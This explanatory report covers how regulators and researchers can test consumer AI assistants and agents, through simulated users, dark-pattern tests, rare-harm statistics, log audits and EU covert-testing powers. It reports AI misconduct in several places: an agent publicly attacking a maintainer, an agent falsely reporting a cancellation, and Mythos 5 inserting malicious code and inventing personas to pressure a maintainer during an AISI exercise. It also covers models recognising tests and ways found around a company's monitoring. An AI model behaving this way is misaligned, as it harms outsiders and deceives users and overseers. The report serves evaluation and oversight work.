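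Testers who need a situation that no published conversation covers have to simulate the user. In *PersonaForge* (2026), judges took 72% of simulated users and 75% of genuine ones for real people, but with only 16 conversations of each kind, the true gap could be much larger. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) adds that each conversation can seem plausible even when the collection as a whole is unlike real use. For example, simulated customers who all write politely and stay on the subject might each seem real but together give a misleading failure rate.

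Testers can check realism before relying on a result. AISI examined whether models could distinguish its tests from its own staff's everyday use of Claude Code, a programming agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some recognition may be unavoidable, because a model could reasonably suspect a test when given a task that nobody would yet give it in practice. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) proposes continuing a real session as a test. If a judge finds the continuation less lifelike than the original session, the tester has introduced the difference. Ordinary consumer requests should be easier to make realistic, since people already ask chatbots about refunds and loans.

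A regulator could also copy the comparison that exposed Volkswagen by giving an assistant the same consumer problems in two forms, as plain test questions and as messages from ordinary customers. If the assistant gave bad advice on 2% of 1,000 test questions and 6% of 1,000 customer messages, the margin of error for the difference would be under two points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the customer messages might be harder to answer because they are longer and less clear. To check, the regulator could add a third set that keeps the customers' wording but says that it is a test. If the assistant gave bad advice on only 2% of that set, the likely cause of the drop would be the announcement.

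## Testing AI agents that buy, book and send messages

The FSA's mystery shoppers could leave the branch before buying anything. A tester who asks an AI agent to book a hotel has less control, because the agent may pay, accept the terms and email the hotel before the tester has read its first message.

In some ways agents are easier to grade than advisers. A tester can check a bank statement to see whether a subscription is still running, while experts can disagree about whether a fund suited a customer. But every test run can leave behind a charge, a booking or a message in a stranger's inbox, and estimating a failure rate takes many runs.

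### Which side the tester is on

A tester can approach a business's agent as a customer. If a shop's agent can issue refunds, the tester might buy headphones, return them and check whether the agent refunds the right amount. This is close to ordinary mystery shopping, and the main burden on the shop is handling a few extra returns.

A tester can also hire a personal agent, give it a task and watch how it treats sellers and anyone else it contacts. Those people are not being tested, and they may not know they are dealing with software. Anthropic describes a case outside any test in which a maintainer of a volunteer-style software project rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. A tester who checked only whether the agent had served its user would have missed the harm to the maintainer.

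### One subscription to cancel

Suppose a tester tells a personal agent: "Cancel my streaming subscription before it renews on 14 May. Don't pay for anything and don't accept another offer." The cancellation page has a large button that pauses the subscription at half price, and a faint link that cancels it. The agent presses the button, reaches a page that reads "You're all set", and tells the tester that it has cancelled the subscription. On 14 May the service charges the tester half price.

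| What to record | What it shows in this case |
|---|---|
| The instructions, word for word | The user had ruled out other offers |
| Every page, in the form the agent received it | The cancellation link was there, but faint |
| Every click, form entry and message, with the time | The agent chose the pause |
| The permissions it had and those it used | It could have checked the user's email for a confirmation, but did not |
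| Money spent, taken from the bank statement | A half-price charge on 14 May |
| What the agent reported afterwards | It said it had cancelled, which was false |

A tester who kept only the last row would have recorded a success. The full record contains evidence of a misread page, a broken instruction and a false report, which may need different fixes. The record is also evidence about the streaming service, whose page may be unlawful.

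The record should separate what the agent did from what the user did. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants*, had language models play car renters and their assistants. Each rental came with a preselected add-on costing up to $12 that had to be cancelled online before a deadline. Renters without an assistant cancelled it on 36% of rentals. When renters had an assistant with permission to cancel, the add-on was cancelled on 97% of rentals.

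That near-perfect success rate overstates how often the assistant did the cancelling. It made only 57% of the cancellations itself, so it cancelled the add-on on about 55% of all rentals. Renters made the rest, following a plan that the assistant had written and they had approved. An assistant that could only give advice did nearly as well, with a success rate of 93%. Where the rental firm accepted cancellations only by phone, success with an assistant fell to 13% at most. A tester who picks only services with an online form will therefore overestimate how well assistants perform.

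### Traps on live websites

The faint cancellation link is one of the dark patterns that EU authorities looked for in 2022. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents fall for designs like it on 55 real websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Starbucks. The researchers added their own dark patterns, rather than relying on existing ones, so that every agent would encounter the same designs. Their browser extension waits for a particular page to load and then changes it, for instance by adding a preselected $99.99 membership. The change appears only in the tester's browser, so other shoppers see the normal site. The extension also records whether the agent fell for the dark pattern.

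An AI model drafted the code for the 123 insertions, and a researcher checked and corrected each one. Twenty-nine people who didn't know what the study was about then each tried 10 to 20 of the 313 shopping tasks. Afterwards, 25 of them said they thought the designs came from the websites.

The table shows how often people and the five agents avoided some of the designs.

| Design | People | Five agents |
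|---|---|---|
| Extra fee hidden behind a link | 18% | 8–15% |
| Preselected option | 44% | 13–37% |
| Confusing wording, such as double negatives | 47% | 34–52% |
| Advert disguised as a normal button | 60% | 45–84% |
| Pop-up advert | 86% | 66–100% |
| All nine designs | 68% | 62–68% |

Guo and colleagues detected no overall difference between people and agents, but the study was too small to show that the two are equally vulnerable. The weakest agent avoided preselected options 13% of the time, compared with 44% for people. With only about 30 cases each, even that gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The people were also young, well-educated and regular online shoppers, who may be harder to fool than most.

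The figures for hidden fees look worse than they are because an agent failed if it never clicked the link that revealed the fee, even if its user would have paid the fee anyway. The figures are closer to a measure of the agents' attention than of money lost.

The agents received different information about the same page. Three of the five read the page's code as well as a picture of the screen, and they closed pop-ups more reliably because the code revealed close buttons that were hard to spot by eye. Two of those three did much worse on disguised adverts. Their software sometimes marked out the button for the model but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. A tester who saved only an ordinary screenshot could not explain either result.

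OpenAI's agent often stopped to ask for confirmation, and the researchers had software answer "yes" each time so that the runs could finish. This removed a safeguard, because a real user might have looked at the basket and said no. The researchers also left out websites that blocked agents with CAPTCHAs. The agents ran on models from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents people use now, though the method would work just as well on those.

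### When the sellers respond

Guo and colleagues tested one agent at a time against shops that did not react to it. But shops may change their prices if many customers use agents. Huang and Xiao studied this in the second part of their experiment, which simulated a market of 200 renters and six rental firms, all played by language models. They gave half the renters an assistant and ran each market both with the firms' prices frozen and with the firms free to adapt.

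When prices were frozen, renters who had an assistant with permission to cancel saved $13.70 a day. When the firms could adapt, they cut their fees and raised their daily rates by about $4.40, and the saving fell to $8.70. A test against sellers who do not respond would have overstated the benefit by more than half.

Of the $8.70, only $5.00 came from cheaper bills. The other $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to finish a booking and taken taxis. A test that counted only avoided fees would have missed that $3.70.

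If renters without an assistant paid for other renters' savings through the higher rates, they paid little in this market. Their spending rose by about $0.40 a day, with a 95% interval from a fall of $0.60 to a rise of $1.30. Applying these figures to real shoppers is risky because the simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, whereas field research cited by Huang and Xiao found that only 0.1% to 1% of shoppers open a licence agreement.

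### A test that reached strangers

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To find out the most the agents could do, AISI switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking and left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

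In the worst case, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the exercise look impossible to complete by permitted means, but agents also overstepped in runs without that mistake.

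The activity began on 25 July. The institute had no monitoring on the test itself and noticed the activity on 28 July because of unusual network traffic. One agent had also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. Runs that can influence each other are not independent, so the usual margin of error for 10 failures in 122 would be too narrow.

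### Replaying the incident

The institute then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted its code. They added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, then let the model continue with a simulated internet.

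Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even when the summary contained all 16 additions. Yet once the summary had about four of them, the model usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 30%.

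Asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it work. A personal agent may well say that it would never accept a preselected add-on, but then fail to remove one from the basket when it shops.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column shows the main reason for not trying that appeared in the models' written reasoning.

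| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
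| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 held back for better reasons, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company found that its newer models behaved far better and suggested that improved training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models were careful only because they recognised a test. Both explanations fit the published results,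 and the newer models may well be both better trained and better at recognising tests.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have behaved worse in the simulation than it would on the real internet, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such misconduct as important evidence. In the July incident, after all, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated.

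### Harm caused by the test itself

AISI had intended its agents to have internet access. In four other incidents, Claude models under test were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them online and they got into real companies' systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August, which shows that testers can harm outsiders without knowing it for months.

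A consumer authority testing a shopping agent is unlikely to cause anything so serious, because it would leave the safeguards on and give the agent a much less risky task. It could still cause smaller harms. An agent might book the last room in a guesthouse during a festival, and if the tester cancels the next day, the family that wanted it may have gone elsewhere. An agent that complains to a shop on its user's behalf might name an employee who did nothing wrong.

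After the July incident, the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most work around the start of October, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring of tests and reviewing how it designs them. The equivalent safeguards for a shopping test would be a prepaid card with a low limit, a list of the websites and addresses the agent can reach, and a person who can stop it.

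The tester can also use software that blocks the agent's last click. If the agent tries to pay for a non-refundable room, the tester sees the mistake and the hotel never receives the booking. But the agent then has no completed purchase to report, so this method can't reveal a false report like the one about the streaming subscription. To find those, the tester has to let some purchases through or show the agent a fake confirmation page.

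### Copies, test accounts and live trials

A tester can run the agent on a copy of a website, on the real site through a test account the seller has set up, or on the real site with real money while somebody watches.

| | Realism | Safety for outsiders | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied website | Low: no real stock, staff or emails, and the agent may notice | High, if the copy really has no internet connection | High to build, low per run |
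| Test account | Medium: real pages, but the seller knows about the test and no money moves | High on that site, but the agent may go elsewhere | Low per run, but needs the seller's agreement |
| Supervised live trial | High | Depends on spending limits and an alert supervisor | High: real purchases and a person watching every run |

Test accounts are better for answering questions about the agent than about the seller, who could improve the cancellation page for the test. The *SusBench* method falls between a copy and a live trial. The pages are real apart from the inserted trap, and many of the tasks ended with an item in the basket rather than a purchase. The method takes less work than building a full copy, as a good insertion took about half an hour, or roughly 60 hours for all 123. But live sites are less predictable. Shops close and products sell out, which helps explain why 6% to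 13% of the agents' runs produced no usable result.

For the most dangerous tests, an AI model can simulate the websites and the people as well. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute used this approach to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The tests could not harm outsiders, but GPT-6 Astra often took its surroundings to be fake.

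An authority could run most of its tests on copies of websites and use a smaller number of live trials to check whether the copies give accurate results. Suppose an agent buys an unwanted extra in 10 of 100 tasks on the copy and in 25 of 100 on the real site. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten, so the copy probably lacks something that affects the agent's behaviour, and the authority should not publish the 10% figure.

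### When one agent buys from another

Suppose a guesthouse uses an agent to sell its rooms. A traveller tells a personal agent to book a refundable room, and the guesthouse's agent offers a "flexible" rate. The traveller's agent accepts and pays €240. Under the guesthouse's terms, guests on that rate can change their dates but can't get a refund.

The CMA holds a business responsible for its own agent, but that does not settle who made this mistake. The guesthouse can argue that its agent used the word correctly and that a human guest would have asked what it meant, while the company behind the traveller's agent can argue that the word was misleading. Two model providers may also be involved, and the traveller may have given a vaguer instruction than they remember. Each company can see only its own agent's instructions, so neither can reconstruct the whole sale.

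A tester can check each agent without the other. Human shoppers could book through the guesthouse's agent, and the traveller's agent could book at other hotels. Suppose 3% of the first set of bookings and 4% of the second end in the wrong kind of room, but 25% do when the two agents deal with each other. Then neither agent is especially unreliable on its own, and the fault lies in how they work together. Either company could fix it. The guesthouse could have its agent write "no refunds", which would protect its own guests. The company behind the traveller's agent could have it always ask about refunds before paying, which would protect its users at every hotel.

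## Records of real conversations and the problem of rare harms

If a quarter of the bookings between two agents go wrong, a tester who makes 11 bookings has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will probably not show up in thousands of tests, but it would occur about 1,000 times a day in a service that holds 100 million conversations daily. The provider's own records are usually the only place to count these failures.

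### How many conversations it takes to see one failure

Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation out of *N*, independently each time. The chance that a single conversation is fine is 1 − 1/*N*, and the chance that *n* conversations are all fine is (1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that has to fall to 5%:

(1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1/*N*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and for large *N* the other logarithm is very close to −1/*N*. Dividing one by the other gives *n* ≈ 3*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

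| How often the fault occurs | Conversations needed | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 50,000 hours |

By the same rule, a tester who doesn't find a particular fault in 3,000 conversations can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000, but can't say that it never happens.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more conversations than observing a single failure. The margin of error, as a share of the rate itself, is roughly 2 ÷ √*k*, where *k* is the number of failures seen. A margin of 20% therefore requires about 100 failures, or ten million conversations for a fault that occurs once in 100,000. If a provider halves the rate of such a fault, and an authority tests 300,000 conversations before the repair and another 300,000 after it, the authority should expect about three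 failures before and one or two after. That difference is too small to show that the repair worked.

Software could hold that many conversations, but the result would describe real use only if they resembled the full range of what people ask.

### Looking where failures are likely

Testers can do much better by choosing situations in which the service is likely to fail. To see why this helps, and what it leaves open, it is useful to write prevalence as a sum over situations:

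prevalence = *s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + *s*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *s* is the share of all conversations in which a situation arises, and each *f* is the failure rate in that situation. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Share of conversations | Failure rate | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks about a refund | 1% | 2% | 200 |
| User asks about combining two medicines | 0.2% | 5% | 100 |
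| User is in a mental health crisis | 0.05% | 10% | 50 |
| Everything else | 98.75% | 0.001% | 10 |
| All conversations | 100% | 0.036% | 360 |

The service fails a user in crisis once in 20,000 conversations. Someone sampling conversations at random would need to read about 60,000 to see a failure, while a tester posing as a user in crisis would need only 29 conversations.

That tester learns that the AI fails in 10% of crisis conversations, but not that crises come up in only 0.05% of all conversations. If they came up in 0.5%, the test results would be identical, but crises would produce 500 failures per million conversations and become the largest item in the table. A tester who gave equal time to the three named situations would report an overall failure rate of 5.7%, almost 160 times the true rate.

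The row for everything else is the most worrying because nobody has tested what it covers. A failure rate of 0.1% there would add nearly 1,000 failures per million, more than all the other rows combined. Targeted tests can't rule that out because the testers chose their targets by guessing where the problems were.

The sum also counts every failure equally. An authority may reasonably care more about the 50 people in crisis than about the 200 who got the wrong refund rule.

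### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often some of these situations arise. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that the company's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the estimated shares can be converted into numbers of people.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
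|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. In the first row, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

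Mystery shopping could not have produced these figures, but they cover people who showed signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT treated badly. To estimate how many were treated badly, an outsider needs the failure rate in the same conversations. OpenAI reported that its new model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company had picked those conversations for their high chance of producing a bad reply, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million therefore does not show how many people ChatGPT fails each week.

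OpenAI said only that bad responses about suicide and self-harm in real use had fallen by an estimated 65%. It gave no rate before or after the fall, so nobody outside the company can use that figure to calculate how common these responses still are.

Test scores alone would have overstated how well two of the three repairs worked in real use. On the difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of bad responses fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, but the estimated drop in real use was 65%. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% in tests and an estimated 80% in real use. For suicide and self-harm, the drops were about the same, at 61% in tests and an estimated 65% in real use.

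Rare signs are also hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other messages raises about ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a lot, and that later figures may not be comparable.

A weekly share can't be converted into a yearly one either. The yearly share would also be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but it could approach 8% if they were different people each week. The next day, Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, called in the New York Times for the company to publish such figures regularly, which would at least show whether the share was rising or falling.

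### Counting conversations that nobody reads

Companies can group and count conversations without staff reading each one. Anthropic published an early method, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar subjects, and uses these to group the conversations. A model names and describes each group, and the system removes groups that are too small or still contain private information. Staff see a name, such as "help with tenancy disputes", and the number of conversations in the group.

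Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations. It also found things that a reader of single conversations would have missed, such as a network of accounts that produced search engine spam through requests that each looked harmless. Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025 by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, instead used categories written in advance. Models assigned messages to these categories, again without anyone reading the messages. About 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. More recently, OpenAI has replayed old conversations to predict a new model's faults and estimate its failure rates on a realistic mix of requests.

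Both ways of counting can miss rare harms. A system like Clio can find groups of conversations that nobody expected, but it hides small groups to protect privacy. If it hides any group with fewer than 100 conversations, it will hide a pattern that occurs once in 100,000, which produces only ten conversations in a million. A detector with a fixed category can find those ten, but only if somebody has already thought of the category.

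The records are also incomplete. Under some business customers' contracts, the provider keeps no conversations, so the only record is the deployer's. A conversation also ends when the user closes the window, so the log may include wrong advice about a refund but not whether the customer lost money.

### A monitoring design from a sales trial

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a field trial of an AI sales agent, offers a more complete design. Between May and September 2026, it covered 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites that sold things like furniture, hotel stays and language courses. Software randomly assigned each visitor to no chat agent, an agent called Javo, an agent running on GPT-5.2 or, on 20 sites, the shop's own staff. Visitors offered Javo spent 10% more on average than those with no agent, so the seller had a good reason to keep it running. Monitoring had to show whether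 the extra sales came from pressure or false claims.

Human auditors reviewed a random sample of 2,000 Javo conversations, 2,000 from the other AI agent and 1,000 from human staff, without knowing which seller they were grading. They stratified the sample by site and month, drawing conversations separately from each site in each month so that busy shops and months could not crowd out quieter ones. They also read every conversation that an automatic monitor had flagged or a visitor had complained about.

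The auditors checked each message from the seller against a written list of faults. For example, "This sofa ships in 3 days" was a fault if the shop's data for that day listed four to six weeks. The list also covered discounts the shop had not authorised, false claims of scarcity, invented reviews, pressure after a refusal, and failing, when asked, to say that the seller was a bot or to hand the visitor over to a person.

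| | Javo | GPT-5.2 agent | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with an unsupported claim | 0.15% | 0.56% | 1% |
| Messages with a prohibited pressure tactic | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Unauthorised offers found | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Under separate stopping rules, the company would pause an agent on a site if unauthorised offers exceeded 0.1% of conversations, if complaints rose above three times the site's earlier rate, or if a reviewer judged that a single incident risked serious harm. It checked these rates weekly, using a statistical test that allows for repeated checks, because a rate checked 22 times is more likely to cross a limit by chance than one checked once. The company paused agents on two sites, for a total of five days, because of unauthorised discounts.

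At an average site, about 200 visitors a week talked to Javo. One unauthorised offer would put that week's rate at about 0.5%, five times the limit. A percentage threshold like this one in effect requires a small deployer to investigate every case.

An authority copying the design should report the random sample and the flagged conversations separately, because mixing them would exaggerate the failure rate. The flagged conversations are the quickest way to find serious cases. The random sample gives the failure rate, and auditors can also use it to check the automatic monitor. If they found ten bad conversations in the sample and the monitor had flagged only six of them, the monitor would be missing about 40% of failures, though ten cases give only a rough estimate.

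The table shows no unauthorised offers in 2,000 conversations. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate of up to 0.15%, or about 680 of the 452,000 visitors who talked to Javo. The evidence is weaker for any single site. If the auditors spread the sample evenly, they read 20 Javo conversations per site, and a site where one conversation in seven went wrong could have passed. The FSA's visits to individual banks had the same weakness.

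The error rate also depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. Javo sent about four messages in a typical conversation, so if the faults fell in different conversations, a fault in 0.15% of messages would affect about 0.6% of conversations, or roughly 2,700 visitors who read something untrue.

The trial has other weaknesses. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and does not claim that the study was registered or had independent statistical review. Auditors may sometimes have guessed who was selling, particularly when it was a person. The list of faults also omits using a customer's money worries to push a product, which other researchers found some models did when given a hidden sales target. A reply can exploit a customer in this way and still pass every factual check. But most of the weaknesses concern who ran the audit and what they looked for, and a regulator could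 fix both while keeping the sampling and stopping rules.

### When the published evidence looks better than the rest

A company that audits itself decides what to count and what to publish. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, has provided evidence on how much this matters. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller internal version.

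In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misconduct was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

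The monitoring described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's own use of its models, not the public's conversations with Claude, so the finding does not show that Anthropic miscounts harm to consumers. The finding is relevant because the monitoring has the same parts, an automatic filter followed by human review. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), about half of the text from Anthropic's AI agents passed through the filter at some point, and staff then reviewed about 50 cases a week. If a filter sees half of the activity and catches 80% of the misconduct in that half, the company could truthfully publish the 80% even though the filter catches only 40% overall.

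The same post says that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new ways around it, some of which Anthropic has since closed. Anthropic withheld details of certain weaknesses from the public report to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. That is a fair reason, since a model that learned the weaknesses could exploit them, but without the details readers could not judge how serious the weaknesses were.

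Giving evaluators more access does not always give the public more evidence. For the fairly light October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or cut their review but cut nothing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed that month to give METR's researchers the same access to its systems as employees have. In November, after an assessment with extensive access to private data, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to protect information that could help its competitors.

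*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a rigorous reviewer from a friendly one, and companies have an incentive to hire the friendly one. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, accepts that trade secrets make full openness impossible.

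Her argument is about the risk of losing control of AI, but it applies more easily to consumer harm. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from the share of refund questions that an assistant gets wrong. Privacy is the stronger objection to publishing consumer records, and it applies much more to the conversations themselves than to counts of them.

### Giving an authority access to the records

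If a provider agrees to give an authority access to its records, or the law requires it to, the authority could copy the logs, send questions for the provider to run under supervision, or have an independent body draw a sample.

| | What the authority can learn | Risk to privacy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the logs | Almost anything in them, including things it did not think to ask at first | High: people's illnesses, debts and confessions sit in a government database | The provider may leave records out, and the authority may lack the staff to analyse them |
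| Supervised queries | Counts for the categories it asks about | Low, if small groups are hidden | The detector may miss cases, and nobody outside sees which |
| Independent sampling | An unbiased failure rate, and some problems nobody expected | Medium: a few vetted people read conversations with names removed | A sample of a few thousand will miss rare harms |

Copying all the logs is hard to justify for routine monitoring. Removing names would not protect users' privacy much, because people mention their jobs, families and towns in what they write. Copying makes more sense when investigating a single complaint, where the user has agreed and the authority needs only a few conversations.

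Supervised queries suit regular counts, such as how many users ask about combining medicines each month. The authority writes the query, the provider runs it on its own servers, and an inspector checks that the software and data are the ones the provider described. To estimate how much the query misses, the authority can use its mystery shoppers. Suppose they use ordinary-looking accounts to hold 200 conversations in which the assistant gives dangerous advice. The authority keeps copies and later asks how many of those conversations the query found. If it found 120, the query catches about 60% of such cases, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. The provider must not know in advance which conversations belong to the shoppers. If any of these conversations are missing from the logs, the records are incomplete.

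Independent sampling works better when combined with flags. Suppose a service has a million conversations and its monitor flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, and find that 100 are bad, which implies about 2,000 bad conversations among all those flagged. They also read 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find none that are bad. By the rule of three, up to 0.15% of the unflagged conversations could still be bad, which is nearly 1,500. The true total is therefore probably between 2,000 and 3,500.

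Nearly all of the remaining doubt comes from conversations the monitor didn't flag. A company's safety team normally reads the flagged ones, but reading more of those would barely reduce the doubt. If the reviewers read 20,000 unflagged conversations and again found nothing, the possible number of missed cases would drop to about 150. Reading those 20,000 conversations at five minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, which a large provider could easily afford.

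## Who may test an AI service under cover, and what follows

An authority needs a provider's cooperation, or a legal order, to read its records of real conversations. It can hold test conversations without either, as long as the provider can't tell who is asking. EU law lets some public authorities hide their identity for this purpose. Researchers and campaign groups have no such power, and a company can close their accounts.

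### Test purchases and samples

Article 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) lets consumer authorities buy goods or services, "under a cover identity" where necessary, and observe, study or test them. This power covers chatbot subscriptions, which are services, but someone testing a free chatbot buys nothing. An authority probably needs no special power to type a question into a public website. It may need one to open an account under a false name, and the regulation doesn't specify whether opening an account counts as a purchase. The regulation covers only breaches that reach beyond one country, so national law determines how an authority may investigate a breach within one country.

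Product authorities have a separate power under Regulation 2019/1020 to acquire samples of a product under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them (European Union, 2024, consolidated text). The AI Act extends this power to every AI system it covers by treating those systems as "products", and it lets authorities take samples remotely, according to *Article 74*, as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

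An authority that buys a toy can keep it and test it again next year. When it samples an AI service, it keeps only the conversations. The system stays on the provider's servers and may change at any time. The authority can prove what the assistant answered on a given day, but it can't test that version again once the system has changed. No court appears to have decided whether a set of conversations counts as a sample.

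Covert investigators also have difficulty paying without revealing who they are. In *The power of authorities to use a cover identity* (2024), a letter to the European Commission, the Dutch Ministry of Finance complained that Dutch authorities could not use their covert powers properly online. Anti-money-laundering rules require a payment to carry correct information about the payer, so the seller could see who was buying. The Dutch had considered gift cards, anonymous credit cards, employees' own bank accounts and hired buyers, but found no lasting solution. Commission officials suggested fake passports or identity cards, which the ministry considered disproportionate and impractical.

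This matters less for a free chatbot than for a shop, but a lot for paid versions, which may run on a different model, and for agents that spend money.

### Duties in force in December 2026

The power to test an AI service is useful only if there is a legal duty the service can be tested against. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table uses dates from the law firm Cooley.

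| AI Act rule | Applies from | What a covert tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on some practices, including seriously harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Individual replies, though harm is hard to show from outside |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Little, since most concern documents and risk management |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | August 2026 | Whether a chatbot does so |
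| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Whether a generated image carries the mark |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Whether an app will undress a photograph of an adult volunteer |
| Main rules for high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Nothing yet |

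Breaking the transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But none of the rules now in force requires an assistant to give correct advice about a refund or a loan. To act against wrong advice, an EU authority has to rely on consumer law, which bans misleading commercial practices whether they come from a person or a machine.

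### Who would do the testing

The European Union's 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office solely responsible under the Act for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office therefore supervises the ChatGPT and Claude apps, while a national authority supervises an airline's chatbot built on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The AI Office has the same power to take samples under cover. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, it may use its powers before it opens an investigation, but must notify the company once it opens one. Covert tests therefore make most sense before that notice. The office can also order a company to keep data and documents, though the article doesn't specify whether this includes an old version of a model.

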